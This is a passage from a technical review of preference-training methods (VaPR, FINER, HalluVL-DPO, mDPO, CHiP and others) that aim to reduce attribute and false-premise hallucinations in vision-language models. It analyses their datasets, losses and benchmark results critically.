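Three people, including some of the researchers, checked 500 pairs spread across the categories. They saw the image, the question and both answers, and decided whether the rejected answer was a hard negative or too similar in content to the chosen one. They accepted 97%. At that rate, about 900 of the 30,000 pairs would be faulty. The checkers' agreement, corrected for chance using Fleiss' kappa, was 0.86 out of a maximum of 1.

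The audit covered the rejected answers, but chosen answers can also be wrong. One reads, "The cheeseburger is described as massive and containing double cheese layers." The phrase "is described as" suggests that the writer worked from a caption, as text-only GPT-4 did when it wrote LLaVA's original training data. Another question asks whether a man would score a touchdown, and the chosen answer is a firm "no". A still photograph can hardly show that, so training on the pair teaches the model to prefer one guess over another.

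Wadhawan and colleagues also measured how similar the two answers were in wording and length. The edit distance in the table is the number of words someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one answer into the other. Long answers are those with more than 100 tokens.

| | VaPR | POVID | HA-DPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Edit distance, all pairs | 6 | 30 | 49 |
| Edit distance, short answers | 3 | 16 | 24 |
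| Edit distance, long answers | 19 | 53 | 65 |
| Difference in length, all pairs (tokens) | 3 | 16 | 18 |

VaPR's chosen and rejected answers are much closer in wording than HA-DPO's, especially when the answers are short. HA-DPO's pairs differ the most even though GPT-4 wrote both versions, so using the same model for both doesn't ensure similar wording.

The chosen and rejected answers still differ slightly in length. The rejected answer was longer in 79% of VaPR's pairs, by about one token, and the chosen answer was longer in the other 21%, by about ten. These shares add up to 100%, but swapping one colour for another should often produce answers of equal length, so the 79% probably includes ties. If it doesn't, always preferring the shorter answer would rank 79% of the pairs correctly. But the chosen answers are about one token longer on average, so the data doesn't consistently favour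 shorter answers.

### Gains by model

Wadhawan and colleagues trained six models with DPO for five passes over the 30,000 pairs, with $\beta = 0.1$. Raising the learning rate tenfold made the models forget earlier skills, and when it was lowered tenfold they learned too little.

Across ten benchmarks, the average relative gain was 6.5% for the LLaVA-1.5 models, 4.0% for Qwen2-VL and 1.5% for Qwen2.5-VL. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA, the gain was about 7%, or 2.3 points. More than half of it came from two benchmarks on which GPT-4 grades open-ended answers. The score on one of these, LLaVA-in-the-Wild, rose from 64.8 to 76.2.

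Neither the main results nor the appendices give separate scores for colour, size or material. The closest is the fine-grained perception score in MMStar, a general test of vision and reasoning. The table also reports POPE as an F1 score, which combines the precision and recall of "yes" answers. The last column is NaturalBench, where each group pairs two similar images with two questions whose answers differ between the images. The NaturalBench scores are low and appear to be the share of groups in which the model answers all four combinations correctly.

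| Model | Average relative gain | Fine-grained perception | POPE | NaturalBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 7% | 26.8 → 27.2 | 85.9 → 85.4 | 12.7 → 14.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 6% | 27.2 → 28.4 | 86.0 → 86.3 | 14.9 → 18.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 5% | 41.6 → 45.6 | 86.5 → 88.3 | 24.3 → 25.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 3% | 50.4 → 51.2 | 87.3 → 87.3 | 30.8 → 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 2% | 46.4 → 47.2 | 86.3 → 86.4 | 25.4 → 26.3 |
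| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1% | 54.0 → 55.2 | 86.3 → 86.9 | 32.0 → 32.8 |

Fine-grained perception improved in all six models, but mostly by very little. The percentages are consistent with 250 questions, so five models gained one to three correct answers each, and Qwen2-VL-2B gained ten. The category also covers more than physical attributes, so the gains are weak evidence that the pairs taught models to recognise colours or materials.

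POPE scores barely changed, and the score for LLaVA-1.5-7B fell slightly. This shows that editing answers this way is not a general remedy for hallucination, though it may still reduce errors about attributes, which POPE doesn't measure.

The gains shrink as the models get stronger. After training on 3,000 pairs, LLaVA-1.5-7B reached 69.9 on LLaVA-in-the-Wild, while Qwen2.5-VL-3B fell from 98.1 to 95.1. Qwen was still below its starting score, at 97.1, after all 30,000 pairs. Wadhawan and colleagues suggest that stronger models need more data before preference training changes them much. The edited answers may also be too easy to reject. A strong model would almost never call a black couch orange, so training it to reject that answer corrects few real mistakes, even though the wording is close to that of the preferred answer.

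### Training on the chosen answers alone

To find out whether the rejected answers were needed, the researchers also fine-tuned each model on VaPR's chosen answers alone. This made the models worse. On MM-Vet, a test of several visual skills in combination, the results were:

| Model | Before | Chosen answers only | DPO on pairs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30.9 | 30.0 | 32.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 62.1 | 52.6 | 65.4 |
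| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 71.0 | 59.0 | 72.4 |

Wadhawan and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting, since 30,000 examples are few compared with the models' original training data. The answers probably contributed too. They were made for LLaVA-1.5, and supervised fine-tuning teaches a newer model to imitate their style as well as their facts. LLaVA, which had already trained on these examples, declined only slightly. In DPO, the preferred and rejected answers share that style and most of their wording, so the update concentrates on the part that differs.

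This comparison is good evidence that the gains came from contrasting true answers with false ones rather than from training on more true answers. It does not show that the false answers had to be hard to distinguish from the true ones, because pairing "hard wood floors" with an absurd alternative or an unrelated sentence might also have avoided the decline.

### Why POVID's pairs were easier

The comparison with POVID bears more directly on difficulty. Wadhawan and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 10,000 VaPR pairs and separately on POVID's 17,000, for the same number of steps. They tracked reward accuracy, which is the share of pairs for which training has raised the chosen answer's log-ratio above the rejected one's:

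$$\text{reward accuracy} = \text{share of pairs with } \rho(y_w) > \rho(y_l)$$

Reward accuracy quickly reached 100% on POVID's pairs, but rose more slowly on VaPR's and never reached 100%. The original model had also given POVID's rejected answers lower probabilities than VaPR's, although the chosen answers in both datasets were about equally likely. The researchers conclude that the model was probably telling POVID's chosen answers from its rejected ones by length and style.

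That is plausible, but there are other explanations. A description with several false details is legitimately easier to reject, because the model needs to recognise only one of them. Longer differences also give training more tokens on which to separate the two answers. Some of VaPR's pairs are mislabelled, which makes 100% accuracy harder to reach without memorising them. To test for shortcuts directly, someone could remove the images and check whether the trained model still ranks POVID's pairs correctly.

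Models trained on VaPR scored higher on average than those trained on POVID, by 4% to 5% for the LLaVA models and 2% to 3% for Qwen2-VL. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 14.0 on NaturalBench with VaPR and 13.2 with POVID, but on POPE it did better with POVID, at 85.9 against 85.2. The datasets also differ in their questions, images and mix of tasks, so similarity in wording may not be the reason for VaPR's lead.

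### From too many "yes" answers to "no"

Before training, all three model families answered "yes" too often on NaturalBench. After training on VaPR, they answered "no" more often than "yes", most clearly with LLaVA-1.5-13B. Wadhawan and colleagues attribute the change to better perception and reasoning.

NaturalBench can't confirm this, because a model could also improve its score just by saying "yes" less often. The correct answers to the benchmark's paired yes/no questions are balanced, so a model that always says "yes" fails every group. If its threshold for "yes" moved closer to the middle, it would pass some groups without getting better at telling the images apart. A model that says "no" more than half the time is also biased, in the other direction.

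The training data doesn't fully explain the shift. The researchers sampled equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers for the yes/no questions, so training shouldn't strongly favour either word. The models may have become better at recognising false claims, as Wadhawan and colleagues believe, or training on the other categories may have made them more cautious. Separate false-positive and false-denial rates for questions about colour and material would help decide between these explanations.

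### Keeping both answers detailed

Most of VaPR's answers are short. When answers are long descriptions, training on preference pairs can teach a model to give less detail if the rejected answers are more detailed than the chosen ones.

Xu, at Meta AI, tried to prevent this by making the chosen and rejected answers equally detailed. Xu describes the rejected answers as minimally altered versions of true ones. For the mug, the chosen answer could be "a white plastic mug with a scuffed rim on an oak desk", and the rejected one could change only "plastic" to "ceramic". The published training examples include a question about an object's material and others about spatial relations and prices.

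The model combines an image encoder with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, so it is much larger than the other models in this section. Supervised fine-tuning on a large collection of examples first teaches it to recognise objects, read text and answer ordinary questions. Xu then turns some of those examples into harder questions for DPO, using roughly 50,000 to 120,000 preference pairs, some of which train the model to reject false assumptions in a question.

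To obtain detailed answers, Xu had a second round of generation add attributes and spatial relations to the short answers from the first stage. Longer examples also appear more often in the training data. An answer of $n$ words gets the weight

$$w(n) = e^{\kappa(n-\mu)}$$

where $\mu$ is the average length in the original data and the positive number $\kappa$ controls how strongly the weighting favours long answers. If $\kappa$ were 0.01, an answer 50 words longer than average would get a weight of 1.65, and one 50 words shorter would get 0.61. Xu capped the weights so that a few extremely long answers would not dominate.

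Three other models judged the results on 839 varied scenes. For each scene, the judge compared an answer from the trained model with one from the original model and could declare a tie.

| Judge | Trained model won | Original model won | Tie | Difference in wins |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 32.9% | 24.7% | 35.0% | 8.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.7% | 30.5% | 26.3% | 7.2 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 37.8% | 31.6% | 26.2% | 6.2 points |

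All three judges preferred the trained model, though it won only 54% to 57% of the comparisons that had a winner. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least as large as the smallest of the three would occur only about 3% of the time.

The cause of the improvement is less clear. The judges chose the better answer overall and did not count hallucinations. Xu reports that the trained model also gave richer, more useful answers, which could win comparisons even if the number of false details stayed the same. As Xu notes, comparing answers in pairs reduces judges' bias towards longer ones, but it may not remove it. The paper also uses "base" for both the model before supervised fine-tuning and the losing model in these comparisons. If these are the same model, the gains include the effects of supervised fine-tuning as well as DPO.

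The evidence on hallucination itself consists of selected examples. In one, the trained model declined to name the species of an unclear insect, while a GPT model and Gemini Flash each named one. Xu, who took or generated many of the images, describes the examples as illustrative case studies. They show the intended behaviour but not how often it occurs. The paper gives no score for materials or any other attribute.

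Xu says the preference dataset can be small because its hard negatives lie close to the boundary between true and false answers. The paper has no experiment with easier negatives, so this remains a hypothesis. Testing it would require training the same model several times on the same images, questions and chosen answers, changing only the rejected answers. For the plastic mug, the rejected answer would be "ceramic" in the first run, "denim" in the second, and a false answer in a different style in the third. If Xu is right, the model from the first run should accept fewer false materials than the others without denying more true ones.

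## Training on questions that contain a false attribute

A user's question can itself contain a false attribute. Someone who asks "What is the cat with the brown coat sitting on?" about a white cat assumes its coat is brown. If the model answers "The brown cat is sitting on a chair", it gets the seat right but repeats a false colour that it might never have produced on its own. The user hasn't asked the model to check the colour, and the word "brown" is part of the input from which it predicts every word of its answer.

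In a preference pair for such a false-premise question, the chosen answer corrects the premise ("The cat's coat is white, not brown") and the rejected answer treats it as true. Xu's training data included some such pairs, and two other studies from 2026 centred their methods on them.

### How often models go along with the question

Models are more likely to accept something when a question presupposes it. *PVFH-Bench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with questions about objects that were absent from a photograph but resembled something in it, such as a magazine where there was only a newspaper. The models were right 77.8% of the time when asked whether the object was there, but they rejected the premise only 43.5% of the time when the question presupposed the object, for instance by asking which side of the picture it was on. In the five models with a reasoning mode, switching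 it on lowered the rejection rate from 60.9% to 40.2%. Wang and colleagues cite the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus, who showed in 1975 that people too are more likely to report later that they saw an absent object if a question has presupposed it.

Ma, Lu and colleagues (2026) also tested false attributes in *FPCO-Dialog*. They asked 20 models three ordinary questions about an object in a picture, then seven more that all contained the same wrong detail, such as "red" for a green train. On average, the models corrected 56% of false identities (a train called a bus), 41% of false attributes and 15% of false locations. They needlessly corrected only about 1% of true descriptions. The first time a false attribute came up, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected it in 81% of cases, GPT-4o in 48%, GPT-5.4 in 43% and GPT-5 in 8%.

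A model that doesn't correct the user may still have detected the error, since GPT-5 is unlikely to be worse at recognising colours than the older GPT-4o. It may treat the wrong colour as a slip that doesn't matter to the question, as a polite person might. Ma and colleagues call this cooperation and do not count it as a mistake. A bare "yes" to the question about the red train is arguably harmless, but "Yes, the red train is on a curve" is an attribute hallucination. A model can also correct the user and still answer the question. Qwen3.6-Plus pointed out that an aeroplane's stripes were red, not blue, and then answered the question about its wings.

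Ordinary training data may encourage models to accept false attributes in questions. Shen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Describe, Don't Ask*, argue that a model trained only on questions whose target exists tends to answer even when the target is missing. They support this only with selected examples.

### Building questions with one false detail

*FINER* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test and a training method. The test is built from scene graphs, which list the objects in a picture, their attributes and the relations between them. One set of questions, FINER-CompreCap, uses existing human-written graphs of 560 photographs. The other, FINER-DOCCI, uses graphs that Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted from long human-written captions of 5,000 photographs.

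A language model then wrote four false variants of every object, attribute and relation. For a grey cat, the false colours might be orange, black, white and brown. The language model didn't see the picture, so some of its variants could be true. To catch these, the researchers showed Qwen2.5-VL-72B the picture with the true phrase and its four variants, and asked it to pick the true one. They measured its certainty by the entropy of its five probabilities:

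$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is zero when Qwen gives one phrase all the probability and 1.61 when it gives all five phrases equal probability. If Qwen picked a false variant with an entropy below a threshold (0.4 or 0.8, depending on the set and the kind of detail), the language model wrote a replacement for that variant. For one picture, Qwen picked "ground" instead of "wall" with an entropy of 0.01 because the ground was clearly visible, so the language model replaced "ground" with "ceiling".

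The filter can also remove false but convincing variants. For an object annotated as grey, Qwen confidently picked "brown", which was then replaced with "pink". If the annotation was right, the change turned a hard question into an easy one.

Xiao and colleagues turned these details into four types of multiple-choice questions. Three types ask whether the picture contains several objects, an object with several attributes, or an object with several relations. If the puppy in the picture is standing, the right answer to a question about a kneeling puppy is "No, but I can see the puppy with a standing posture". The fourth type, the "what" question, presupposes an attribute, as in "What is the dog with yellow fur standing under?" The right option corrects the fur color, and the other four name pieces of furniture, including the table the dog is actually standing under.

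Every question has a twin in which all the details are true, and a model gets credit only for answering both correctly:

$$\text{paired accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\text{true version right}]_i \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{false version right}]_i$$

A model that accepts everything or denies everything scores zero, and random guessing scores 4%. In a trial with 20 questions of each type per set, people scored between 90% and 97.5%.

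### Finer details or longer questions

A simpler experiment had motivated this design. Xiao and colleagues asked InternVL3.5-14B, an open VLM, yes/no questions at seven levels of detail. Each question contained exactly one error, so the correct answer was always "no". For a white cat on a blue and white chair, the levels were:

| Level | True details in the question | False detail |
|---:|---|---|
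| 1 | None | A wolf |
| 2 | Cat | Brown coat |
| 3 | Cat, coat | Head tilted backward |
| 4 | Cat, coat, head | Drooping ears |
| 5 | Cat, coat, head, ears, chair | Sitting below the chair |
| 6 | Cat, coat, head, ears, sitting on something | A sofa |
| 7 | Cat, coat, head, ears, sitting on a chair | Purple and orange chair |

On 320 examples from FINER-CompreCap, the model's accuracy at rejecting false descriptions fell from about 80% at level 1 to about 20% at levels 5 to 7. On 1,687 examples from FINER-DOCCI, it fell from about 58% to about 15% at the last two levels.

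Xiao and colleagues attribute the fall to increasingly fine-grained questions, but a purple chair isn't a finer detail than a brown coat. The questions do get steadily longer from level to level, and they contain more true details. A model would fail in the same way if it added up the evidence for a description instead of checking for a single mismatch. Suppose each true detail adds 1 to the log-odds of "yes" and each false one subtracts 2. With one true detail and one false one, the total is −1 and the model answers "no". With four true details and one false one, the total is +2 and the model answers "yes", although it detected the error just as clearly.

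The main benchmark varies the number of details within a single type of question, so a false attribute appears only among true attributes. Paired accuracy still fell as the number of details grew, so the kind of false detail can't explain the whole decline. Accuracy fell much less for objects than for attributes or relations, but object questions also grow more slowly in length because each object takes only a word or two.

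Next, the researchers took questions with three details and moved the false one between first, second and third place, which kept the content and length almost the same. Qwen2.5-VL-7B still did about 15 points worse on objects when the false detail came last than when it came first, so the difficulty depends partly on the order of the details.

Finally, Xiao and colleagues repeated the seven levels with multiple-choice questions and added true versions of the descriptions. Accuracy fell again, and the models accepted false descriptions far more often than they denied true ones. Long questions evidently don't just confuse the models, since they would then make both kinds of error. The models may be adding up the true details in a description, but a tendency to say "yes" to anything long would produce the same pattern.

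Together, the results are better explained by the questions being mostly true than by their details being finer, but they don't separate the effect of true content from that of length. A test could keep the error in a question fixed, such as the brown coat, and follow it with either more true details or equally long filler that claims nothing about the picture.

### The training pairs

For training, Xiao and colleagues used different images with long captions. Phi-4-14B, a text-only language model, extracted phrases from each caption and changed one detail in each. Every change led to two preference pairs:

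| Question asks about | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| A car with a chrome bumper (true) | Yes, with a chrome bumper | No, but with a yellow bumper |
| A car with a yellow bumper (false) | No, but with a chrome bumper | Yes, with a yellow bumper |

The chosen answer starts with "yes" in one pair and "no" in the other, so a model can't lower its loss by always preferring one of them. But both chosen answers mention the chrome bumper and both rejected answers mention the yellow one, and Phi-4 wrote all the false details. A model could rank many pairs correctly by learning which details sound invented, without using the image. Xiao and colleagues found that long training brought the loss on held-out pairs close to zero but improved test results little or not at all. This shortcut would have that effect, but so would pairs that are easy to rank.

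The pairs for "what" questions can also teach the model to correct the user without answering the question. One question asks where a man with a red and gold tie is. The chosen answer says only that his tie is black and gold. The rejected answer, "At a wooden podium with two microphones", gives his location correctly but doesn't mention the tie. A better chosen answer would correct the user and answer the question, as Qwen3.6-Plus did with the aeroplane: "His tie is black and gold, and he is at a wooden podium with two microphones."

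The researchers trained four models with ordinary DPO and $\beta = 0.1$, for one pass over 40,000 pairs (LLaVA-1.6), 120,000 (Qwen2.5-VL) or 160,000 (both InternVL models). They call the method FINER-Tuning.

### Results on attributes

The table gives paired accuracy before and after training on the two question types that concern false attributes. The last two models had no such training and serve as a comparison.

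| Model | Several attributes, CompreCap | Several attributes, DOCCI | "What" questions, CompreCap | "What" questions, DOCCI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 13.0% → 38.4% | 12.3% → 29.4% | 15.3% → 22.1% | 13.3% → 18.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.5% → 67.0% | 47.5% → 52.2% | 28.9% → 34.8% | 23.4% → 28.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 72.5% → 78.9% | 54.3% → 60.1% | 23.5% → 34.2% | 16.8% → 23.7% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 68.1% → 78.9% | 55.9% → 65.0% | 21.8% → 30.1% | 15.6% → 23.0% |
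| InternVL3.5-38B | 78.1% | 64.8% | 50.9% | 36.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.3% | 64.5% | 58.2% | 49.6% |

Training improved every score. On questions with several attributes, it brought the 14-billion-parameter InternVL level with the 38-billion-parameter one and with Gemini 2.5 Flash. On FINER-CompreCap, the 14-billion-parameter model gained 4.2 points on questions with one attribute, 18.3 with two and 19.1 with three. It improved most on questions about several relations, where its score rose from 47.0% to 71.2%.

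The "what" questions, like the one about the brown cat, remained much harder. All four trained models failed on about two thirds or more of the pairs and still scored well below the two larger models.

Xiao and colleagues trained InternVL3.5-8B on one question type at a time, using 160,000 pairs each time. Training only on attribute questions raised its score on them from 71.9% to 76.7% but barely changed its score on "what" questions (25.5% to 26.5%). Training only on "what" questions raised that score to 46.5%, ten points more than training on the full mixture did. These results suggest that a model can learn to answer "no" when asked whether the cat has a brown coat, yet still accept the brown coat when a question mentions it but asks about the chair. Developers who want the model to reject the false attribute in both cases need to train on both kinds of question.

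### Effects on other tests

Scores on tests of single attributes hardly changed. On AMBER's attribute questions, the four models' scores changed by −1.0 to +1.6 points. POPE accuracy rose by less than one point for each model. The share of hallucinated answers on MMHal fell by one to five points, and the average over six general benchmarks rose by 0.3 to 1.9 points.

The changes were larger and more informative on HaloQuest, which requires free-form answers. One part of it consists of false-premise questions, mostly about absent objects, and another part consists of pictures that are hard to interpret.

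| Model | False-premise questions | Visually difficult questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 42.9 → 73.9 | 50.5 → 50.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.2 → 87.5 | 66.5 → 65.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 64.4 → 80.7 | 66.5 → 65.9 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 70.0 → 79.2 | 63.7 → 63.7 |

Training on multiple-choice questions that contain a false attribute also improved the models' responses to questions about absent objects and their free-text answers. But the models got no better at interpreting difficult pictures. They seem to have learned to compare the question with what they could already see.

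### Questions that presuppose an absent object

*When Prompts Override Vision* studies questions that wrongly assume an object is present. Its benchmark, HalluScope, has four questions for each picture. The first three ask whether the picture contains a particular object: one that is present, a random one that is absent, and an absent one that would fit the scene. The fourth asks about an attribute of that last object. For a baseball scene without a cap, the fourth question is "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?"

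To find a fitting object, the researchers measured how much more often two objects $a$ and $b$ appear in the same picture than chance would predict:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

For each candidate, they added up its positive values with all the objects in the scene, then took the highest-scoring candidate that was absent from the scene. If caps appear in 5% of pictures, bats in 4% and both in 2%, the value for the pair is $\log 10$, or 2.30.

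On the half of the benchmark that uses human object labels, InternVL3.5-8B confirmed 98.6% of present objects and denied 94.1% of random absent ones, but denied only 64.9% of the fitting ones. When the question presupposed the fitting object, InternVL3.5-8B rejected the premise only 41.6% of the time, and LLaVA-1.5 only 6.3%. These scores may be too high, because GPT-5-mini judged only whether an answer indicated that the object was present, and was instructed to treat ambiguous answers as saying it was absent.

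HalluVL-DPO trains a model on generated images and the model's own answers. The model produces the chosen answer when given a correct hint about which objects are present, and the rejected answer when given a misleading hint. In half of the training questions that presuppose an object, the object is present.

Such hints control whether an answer mentions an object but not which attributes it gives. The researchers therefore added pairs in which both answers acknowledge an object that is in the image, but the rejected one misdescribes it. GPT-5-mini received a question and its correct answer, and wrote a plausible false answer. In one pair, the correct answer is that the lights on some skyscrapers are mostly blue and white, and the false answer is that they are mostly red and yellow. These pairs most resemble the hard negatives in earlier sections. However, the pipeline verifies only that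 the object is present, so a chosen answer can also name the wrong colour.

A second version of the method multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a weight. GPT-5-mini scored each pair 1 if the two answers meant nearly the same thing, 2 if they differed in attributes, and 3 if one mentioned an object that the other didn't. The weight is this score divided by the average score for that type of question, so attribute pairs as a group don't lose influence.

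The researchers trained LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B on 20,000 pairs. The last two rows of the table below come from CP-Bench, an existing test with 750 false and 750 true presuppositions about objects.

| | LLaVA before | LLaVA after | LLaVA, weighted | Qwen before | Qwen after | Qwen, weighted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Present objects confirmed | 94.9% | 87.4% | 84.3% | 93.3% | 93.4% | 92.0% |
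| Fitting absent objects denied | 58.5% | 76.5% | 81.3% | 85.3% | 83.3% | 84.8% |
| False premises rejected, HalluScope | 5.9% | 83.5% | 84.7% | 58.0% | 80.4% | 82.8% |
| False premises rejected, CP-Bench | 0.5% | 71.2% | 73.5% | 19.2% | 63.4% | 75.0% |
| True premises accepted, CP-Bench | 100% | 75.5% | 72.4% | 88.0% | 75.3% | 69.6% |

Both models became far better at rejecting false premises. Qwen did not get better at recognising absent objects. Like the models in *FINER*, it seems to have started using visual information it could already detect.

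The researchers then left out one type of pair at a time while keeping the total at 20,000. For most types, this mainly lowered scores on tests with similar questions, but leaving out the attribute pairs lowered scores on every test. The attribute pairs also contributed more than the hint-based pairs for the same questions. These results are encouraging for hard negatives that change an attribute, but no test has a separate score for false attributes of real objects, so it's unclear whether the pairs improved the skill they were written for.

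### Checking the premise or just saying "no"

After training, both models tested on CP-Bench wrongly rejected about a quarter of the true premises, and the weighted versions rejected slightly more. Some of the gains in the table could come from models objecting more often, regardless of what the picture shows.

A general increase in rejections can't explain the whole change. If a model rejects a fixed share of premises at random, the percentage of false premises it rejects and the percentage of true ones it accepts add up to 100. For LLaVA, the sum rose from 100.5 before training to 146.8 after it. For Qwen, it rose from 107.2 to 138.7. Both models therefore learned to tell true premises from false ones in their answers, but they also rejected too many true ones. The judge counted "I can't tell" as a rejection, so part of the drop in accepted true premises may reflect caution about an attribute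 rather than denial of the object.

The mix of training pairs affects how readily a model denies that an object is present. After training on 9,000 pairs that all had a score of 2, LLaVA confirmed 88.4% of present objects and rejected 64% of HalluScope's false premises. After training on 9,000 pairs that all had a score of 3, it confirmed only 74.7% of present objects but rejected 81.1% of the false premises. The researchers attribute the drop in confirmations to the larger number of score-3 pairs in which the chosen answer denies an object.

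*FINER* is less vulnerable to this problem because its score also requires a correct answer to the true version. A model with a paired accuracy of 78.9% must have answered at least 78.9% of the true versions correctly. On the "what" questions, the trained models scored between 18.5% and 34.8%, which is too low to rule out frequent needless corrections. As with NaturalBench, paired accuracy can also rise when a model that said "yes" too often moves its threshold towards the middle.

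On the easiest version of POPE, accuracy fell by 0.6 points for the smaller InternVL and 0.4 for the larger one, which could mean that the models had begun to deny objects that are really there. But on the same version of RePOPE, which corrects POPE's labelling errors, their accuracy rose by 0.5 and 1.1 points. At least some of the apparent new errors were therefore probably correct denials of objects that POPE wrongly labels as present.

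Xiao and colleagues also trained InternVL3.5-8B without the true-premise questions. With DPO, the model still improved on several attributes, scoring 75.2%, compared with 71.9% before training and 78.3% after training on both kinds of question. Its RePOPE accuracy was the same as with both kinds. Supervised fine-tuning on the false-premise questions alone lowered RePOPE accuracy from 91.5% to 69.1%, but with the true-premise questions included it was 92.2%. Supervised fine-tuning used a learning rate 20 times as high as DPO's, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two methods. The supervised result does show that a model can become much worse at ordinary questions when every question in its training set contains an error.

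## Using altered images so that the answer depends on the picture

In the preference pairs described so far, both answers belong to the same picture, which leaves room for the text-only shortcuts discussed earlier.

*mDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested how much the pictures contribute to such training. The researchers trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small open VLM, on 10,000 preference pairs, then repeated the training with every image removed. The version trained without images did about as well on MMHal as the one trained with them, or slightly better. DPO with images had raised the score only from 2.11 to 2.28 out of 6, so there was little benefit to lose, but the result does suggest that the model was learning mostly about text from the pairs. To address this, they added pairs in which the answer stays the same and the picture changes.

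### Comparing answers and comparing images

Let $I_w$ be a photograph of a plastic mug and $I_l$ a photograph of a ceramic one. Let $\rho(y \mid I)$ be the log-ratio from the DPO loss, for answer $y$ to a question about image $I$. The ordinary loss and the image-side loss for one pair are then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w \mid I_w) - \rho(y_l \mid I_w)]\big)$$

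$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w \mid I_w) - \rho(y_w \mid I_l)]\big)$$

Suppose the model starts by giving "plastic" a probability of 0.2 and "ceramic" 0.6 for both photographs. It then learns, without using the images, to give "plastic" 0.4 and "ceramic" 0.3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ordinary loss falls from 0.69 to 0.63, as in the first mug example. The image-side loss stays at 0.69 because "plastic" has become twice as likely for both photographs, so the difference between its log-ratios is zero. The model could lower the image-side loss to 0.63 by raising "plastic" to 0.4 for the plastic mug and lowering it to 0.1 for the ceramic one.

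The two photographs and two answers make four combinations:

| | "The mug is plastic." | "The mug is ceramic." |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the plastic mug | True | False |
| Photograph of the ceramic mug | False | True |

Ordinary DPO compares two cells in the same row, and the image-side loss compares two in the same column. If developers use both rows or both columns, the gaps add up to the same total. With $P$ and $C$ for the photographs and $p$ and $c$ for the answers,

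$$[\rho(p|P)-\rho(c|P)] + [\rho(c|C)-\rho(p|C)] = [\rho(p|P)-\rho(p|C)] + [\rho(c|C)-\rho(c|P)]$$

Balanced ordinary pairs therefore reward much the same skill as image-side pairs. But ordinary DPO needs a correct answer for the second photograph, while the image-side loss needs only an image for which the first answer is wrong.

Wang and colleagues added the image-side loss to ordinary DPO, along with an anchor, a third term that pushes the chosen answer's probability above its level in the reference model:

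$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\rho(y_w \mid I_w)\big)$$

On Object HalBench, 43.0% of Bunny's descriptions contained a hallucinated object before training. The share was 44.3% after ordinary DPO and 27.0% after training with all three terms. Removing the image-side term raised the share from 27.0% to 40.3%, while removing the anchor raised it to 34.3%, so most of the improvement came from the image-side term.

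The results for attributes were much less encouraging. On MMHal's attribute questions, Bunny's score fell from 3.92 out of 6 to 3.25 after ordinary DPO and 3.08 after the full method. The scores are consistent with there being only 12 attribute questions, so the fall may be noise, but the results give no sign that the method helped with attributes. The largest gain was on questions with a false premise, where the score rose from 0.83 to 4.17.

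### Crops, noise and unrelated images

Wang and colleagues made most of their rejected images by taking a random crop of less than 20% of the original. These crops don't teach the model anything about materials. If the crop misses the mug, the model can reject "The mug is plastic" because no mug is visible, without having to tell plastic from ceramic. If the crop contains the mug, the sentence is still true of the rejected image, so the label is wrong.

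In *CHiP*, Fu, Huangfu and colleagues (2025) compared other ways of corrupting an image. They trained LLaVA-1.6-7B on 5,000 pairs with an image-side loss and ordinary losses that compared whole answers, changed phrases and single tokens. For both studies, the table gives the share of Object HalBench descriptions that contain a hallucinated object.

| Rejected image | mDPO, Bunny-3B | CHiP, LLaVA-1.6-7B |
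|---|---:|---:|
| No image-side term | 40.3% | 9.2% |
| Unrelated photograph | 40.7% | 10.9% |
| Black image | | 9.4% |
| Rotated original | | 7.8% |
| Crop of 20% to 50% | 33.7% | |
| Crop of under 20% | 27.0% | |
| Crop, size not given | | 5.8% |
| Original with added noise | | 4.9% |

In both studies, training with an unrelated photograph worked no better than leaving out the image-side term. A model can detect the mismatch between a description of a kitchen and a photograph of a beach without using the details of the image. Images that kept part of the original worked best.

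Fu and colleagues also varied how many small steps of noise they added, and got the best results with 500. They suggest that with fewer steps the two images are so alike that it is doubtful whether one fits the answer better, while with more steps the difference is too obvious to teach the model much.

For attributes, the right amount of noise would depend on the property. Moderate noise might hide the fine texture that distinguishes plastic from glazed clay but leave the mug visibly white. The noisy image would then be a fair negative for "The mug is plastic" but not for "The mug is white". Even for the material, noise only makes the claim unsupported, not false, because the training pair has no image of a ceramic mug. CHiP's evidence is mostly about objects, and its MMHal results don't separate out the attribute questions.

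### What an edit has to hold fixed

Image-editing models can now produce a closer match, such as a picture of the same desk with the same mug in a different material. Such a pair tests a model's perception of the material only if the two pictures are otherwise identical.

| | To test colour | To test material |
|---|---|---|
| Must change | Surface colour and its tint on nearby surfaces | Gloss, texture, translucency, edges and seams |
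| Must stay the same on the object | Material, gloss, shape, size, position | Colour, shape, size, position |
| Must stay the same in the scene | Background, camera angle, light, sharpness, style | Background, camera angle, light, sharpness, style |

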